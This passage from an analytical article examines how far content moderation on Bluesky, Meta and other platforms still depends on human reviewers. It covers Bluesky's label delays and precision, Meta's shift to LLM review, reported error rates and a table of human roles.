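The paper's introduction gives a median labeling time of 7.1 seconds for pornography, which is far too short for human review of millions of posts. Bluesky's transparency report confirms that people apply the labels for rudeness, threats and intolerance. It also shows that people applied 18% of the labels for nudity and 8% of those for self-harm, where most labels appeared within seconds but some took days.

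Labels with long delays make up about 6% of the total, so Bluesky could describe its labelling as roughly 94% automated, even though people apply the labels for threats. An overall percentage mostly reflects how common pornography is on the service.

Delay is only a proxy for human work, because it includes the time a post spends waiting. A moderator may need ten seconds to judge a rude reply that nobody reported for a week. Software can also act late, as when Meta's matching system removed the Colombian police cartoon sixteen months after a user posted it. Pinterest's median delay of 372 days is therefore not evidence of painstaking human review. On Bluesky, software takes longer to label some posts with links because it has to fetch the preview image from another site.

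Another Bluesky label, for sexual art and drawings, had a median delay of 10.8 days, although Bluesky's 2025 report lists none of these labels as manual. According to the company's previous report, it mostly applied this label after users appealed an automated label. The delay therefore probably reflects human work on appeals, which the 2025 count of manual labels doesn't show.

One human decision can also cover many posts. The researchers found only 31,000 distinct posts among about 210,000 that Bluesky had taken down. A moderator may have judged a spam message once and let software remove the copies, but the delay before removal would look the same if someone had read each copy.

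### What Bluesky's people and software find

To test the labels, the researchers judged 1,000 labelled posts and agreed that 83.7% were harmful. They drew roughly equal numbers from nine labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Weighting the results by how often Bluesky used each label raises the precision to about 95%, because every sampled pornography label was correct.

Precision was 90% for Bluesky's mostly automated labels and 76% for those that involve people more. For rudeness it was only 51%. Bluesky's moderators handle the more subjective rules, so the gap doesn't show that they are worse than its software. The researchers also judged each post without its thread, and 97% of the rude posts in the sample were replies. Bluesky's moderators could presumably read the message before a reply such as "You would say that", which may be friendly or cruel depending on that message.

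The service's recall was much lower. Among 1,000 random posts, the researchers found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled six, or 22%. With so few harmful posts, the true figure could plausibly be between 11% and 41%. The earlier comparison with Gemini 3.5 found that Bluesky's system caught only about three of 27, which adds to the uncertainty.

Bluesky labelled six of the ten harmful posts in the mostly automated categories, but none of the 17 in the categories that depend more on people. An insult that nobody reports will probably stay unlabelled, no matter how good the moderators are.

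Some of the software's misses come from settings that people chose. Bluesky uses a commercial classifier that scores images in 128 classes, and Bluesky's published rules use 16 of them. For example, the self-harm label requires a score of at least 0.96. Researchers collected 336 unlabelled images that resembled labelled ones and ran them through these rules. The rules flagged 47, and annotators found another 36 harmful images among the rest. In 22 of the 36, a relevant score fell between 0.55 and the threshold. The other 14 scored highly only in classes that the rules don't use.

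The published rules date from 2024 and may have changed, though they reproduced 93% of Bluesky's labels in a test. Lower thresholds would catch some of the missed images, but the researchers did not measure how many harmless images they would also label. Still, the test shows that a few settings can affect more posts than the moderators will read.

### Meta replaces reviewers

In March 2026, Meta said it planned to use more AI and fewer outside vendors over "the next few years." Bloomberg names Accenture as one vendor that has supplied reviewers. Meta said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. It also planned to strengthen its own team of specialists.

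Under Meta's plan, people would still write rules, train models and make the most complex decisions, but Meta's two descriptions of the plan differ slightly on people's role in appeals against disabled accounts. People make the final decision in one description, while in the other they play "a key role", which could mean deciding every appeal or only supervising software that decides them.

The change seems to have gone faster than Meta's schedule suggests. The Financial Times reported on 25 June that LLMs had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests. iFeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) attributes the report to four people familiar with the matter and dates the replacement to 2026. The Decoder dates it to 2025, in which case much of the change came before the public announcement. Meta reportedly wanted LLMs to handle more than 90% of requests for some types of content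 by the end of 2026.

The figure of one half refers to human reviews, not to all of Meta's moderation decisions, most of which classifiers already made. It doesn't necessarily mean that half the reviewers have gone, because if the LLMs took the quickest cases, the remaining half could need well over half of the original staff time.

According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta trained its moderation LLMs partly on people's decisions in appeals. As people decide fewer cases, Meta will have fewer recent human decisions for training later models, unless it pays people to label examples separately. Insiders expected relying more on AI to save billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the reason and cited better quality.

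### What 13% fewer mistakes could mean

Meta bases its claim of better quality on internal tests in which the new systems made, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more real violations. As Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out, nobody has independently verified these figures, and the available accounts don't explain what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered.

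An AI system that makes fewer mistakes than people may still remove more harmless posts, depending on what counts as a mistake. Suppose a test contains 300 violations, and people find 200, miss 100 and wrongly remove 30 harmless posts. An AI system that finds 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer mistakes finds 220 violations and misses 80. If "mistakes" means only wrongful removals, the AI makes about 26. If the word also covers missed violations, people make 130 mistakes and the AI makes about 113. Of those, 80 are missed violations and about 33 are wrongful removals, three more than people make.

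Meta's claim could therefore be true even if the new systems remove more harmless posts than people did. The test results that Aswad and colleagues want Meta to publish could settle the question.

The total number of mistakes also depends on volume. An AI system that makes 13% fewer mistakes per item will make more mistakes overall once it handles about 15% more items. The increase may be justified if the extra items include many scams or threats, but users who lose harmless posts would still notice it.

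### What Meta's employees describe

In November 2026, Meta employees anonymously told the Guardian that the new systems often remove harmless posts and misunderstand context, especially in languages other than English. They said each fault reaches more users because software works so much faster than people. One employee described the remaining moderation staff as "skeleton teams".

Accounts of the Guardian's report differ on the size of the cuts. Infobae reports that some teams shrank to a half or a third of their former size, while *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they kept a half or two-thirds. Some teams had disappeared altogether, and an employee who tried to raise a problem with one found out only when nobody answered.

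Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta* adds that the cuts affected full-time employees who handled complex cases as well as low-paid contractors. If so, Meta has been losing some of the expertise it promised to keep in its March plan. Employees also said it had become much harder for users to reach someone who could reverse a decision, even if they knew somebody at the company.

These employees can describe their own teams but may not see the whole company, and people who object to a change are more likely to talk to a newspaper. Meta rejects the criticism and says users can still appeal. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026) reports that the layoffs began in May, but the 8,000 figure covers all of Meta. No public count shows how many moderators have left.

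Outside complaints have also increased. Repro Uncensored recorded 514 incidents of suspected censorship on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The increase may only reflect the group becoming better known, and a recorded incident is not necessarily a mistake or the work of AI. Across all platforms, the group could document a reply to only 98 of 296 reported appeals, and Infobae notes that nobody knows whether a person wrote them.

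Meta's own announcements confirm that it is replacing some human review with AI. Claims about the speed of the change come from unnamed insiders, and claims about the size of the team cuts come from anonymous employees. The claim that accuracy has improved relies on tests Meta has not published. Meta could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing, for each language, how many items people reviewed before and after the change and how often decisions in each period were wrong.

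### Human involvement by role

The best available figures come from different services and years, so they can't be added together or compared as if they described one pipeline.

| Role | What is known | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-writer | Meta says people still write its rules | How many people do this, and how much of the drafting they leave to models |
| Labeller | Google used 550 raters to label videos in 2022; Pinterest now uses an LLM for most of the labels behind its measurements | People's share of the labels that train current systems |
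| List-keeper | Meta requires two reviewers to add an image to some lists | How many listed items a person has checked, and how often people remove mistakes |
| Threshold-setter | Bluesky's published rules act on 16 of 128 image scores | Who sets the thresholds on most services, and how often they revise them |
| Flagger | Formal notices of illegal content led to about 0.1% of Facebook's statements in the EU database | The share of all detections that began with an ordinary user's report |
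| Reviewer | People may have taken part in up to 9% of TikTok's recorded decisions; labels that seem to involve people make up about 6% of Bluesky's total; LLMs have reportedly replaced about half of Meta's human review requests | Time spent on each item, the number of posts that reviewers leave up, and how often they overrule the software |
| Specialist | OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026; Meta employees report cuts among staff who handle complex cases | How many cases specialists examine and close, and how many specialists remain at Meta |
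| Appeal reviewer | Meta says it checks appeals automatically but promises human involvement when users appeal against disabled accounts | The share of appeals that a person reads |
| Auditor | The largest platforms in the EU must have an independent audit every year | How many individual decisions auditors examine again |
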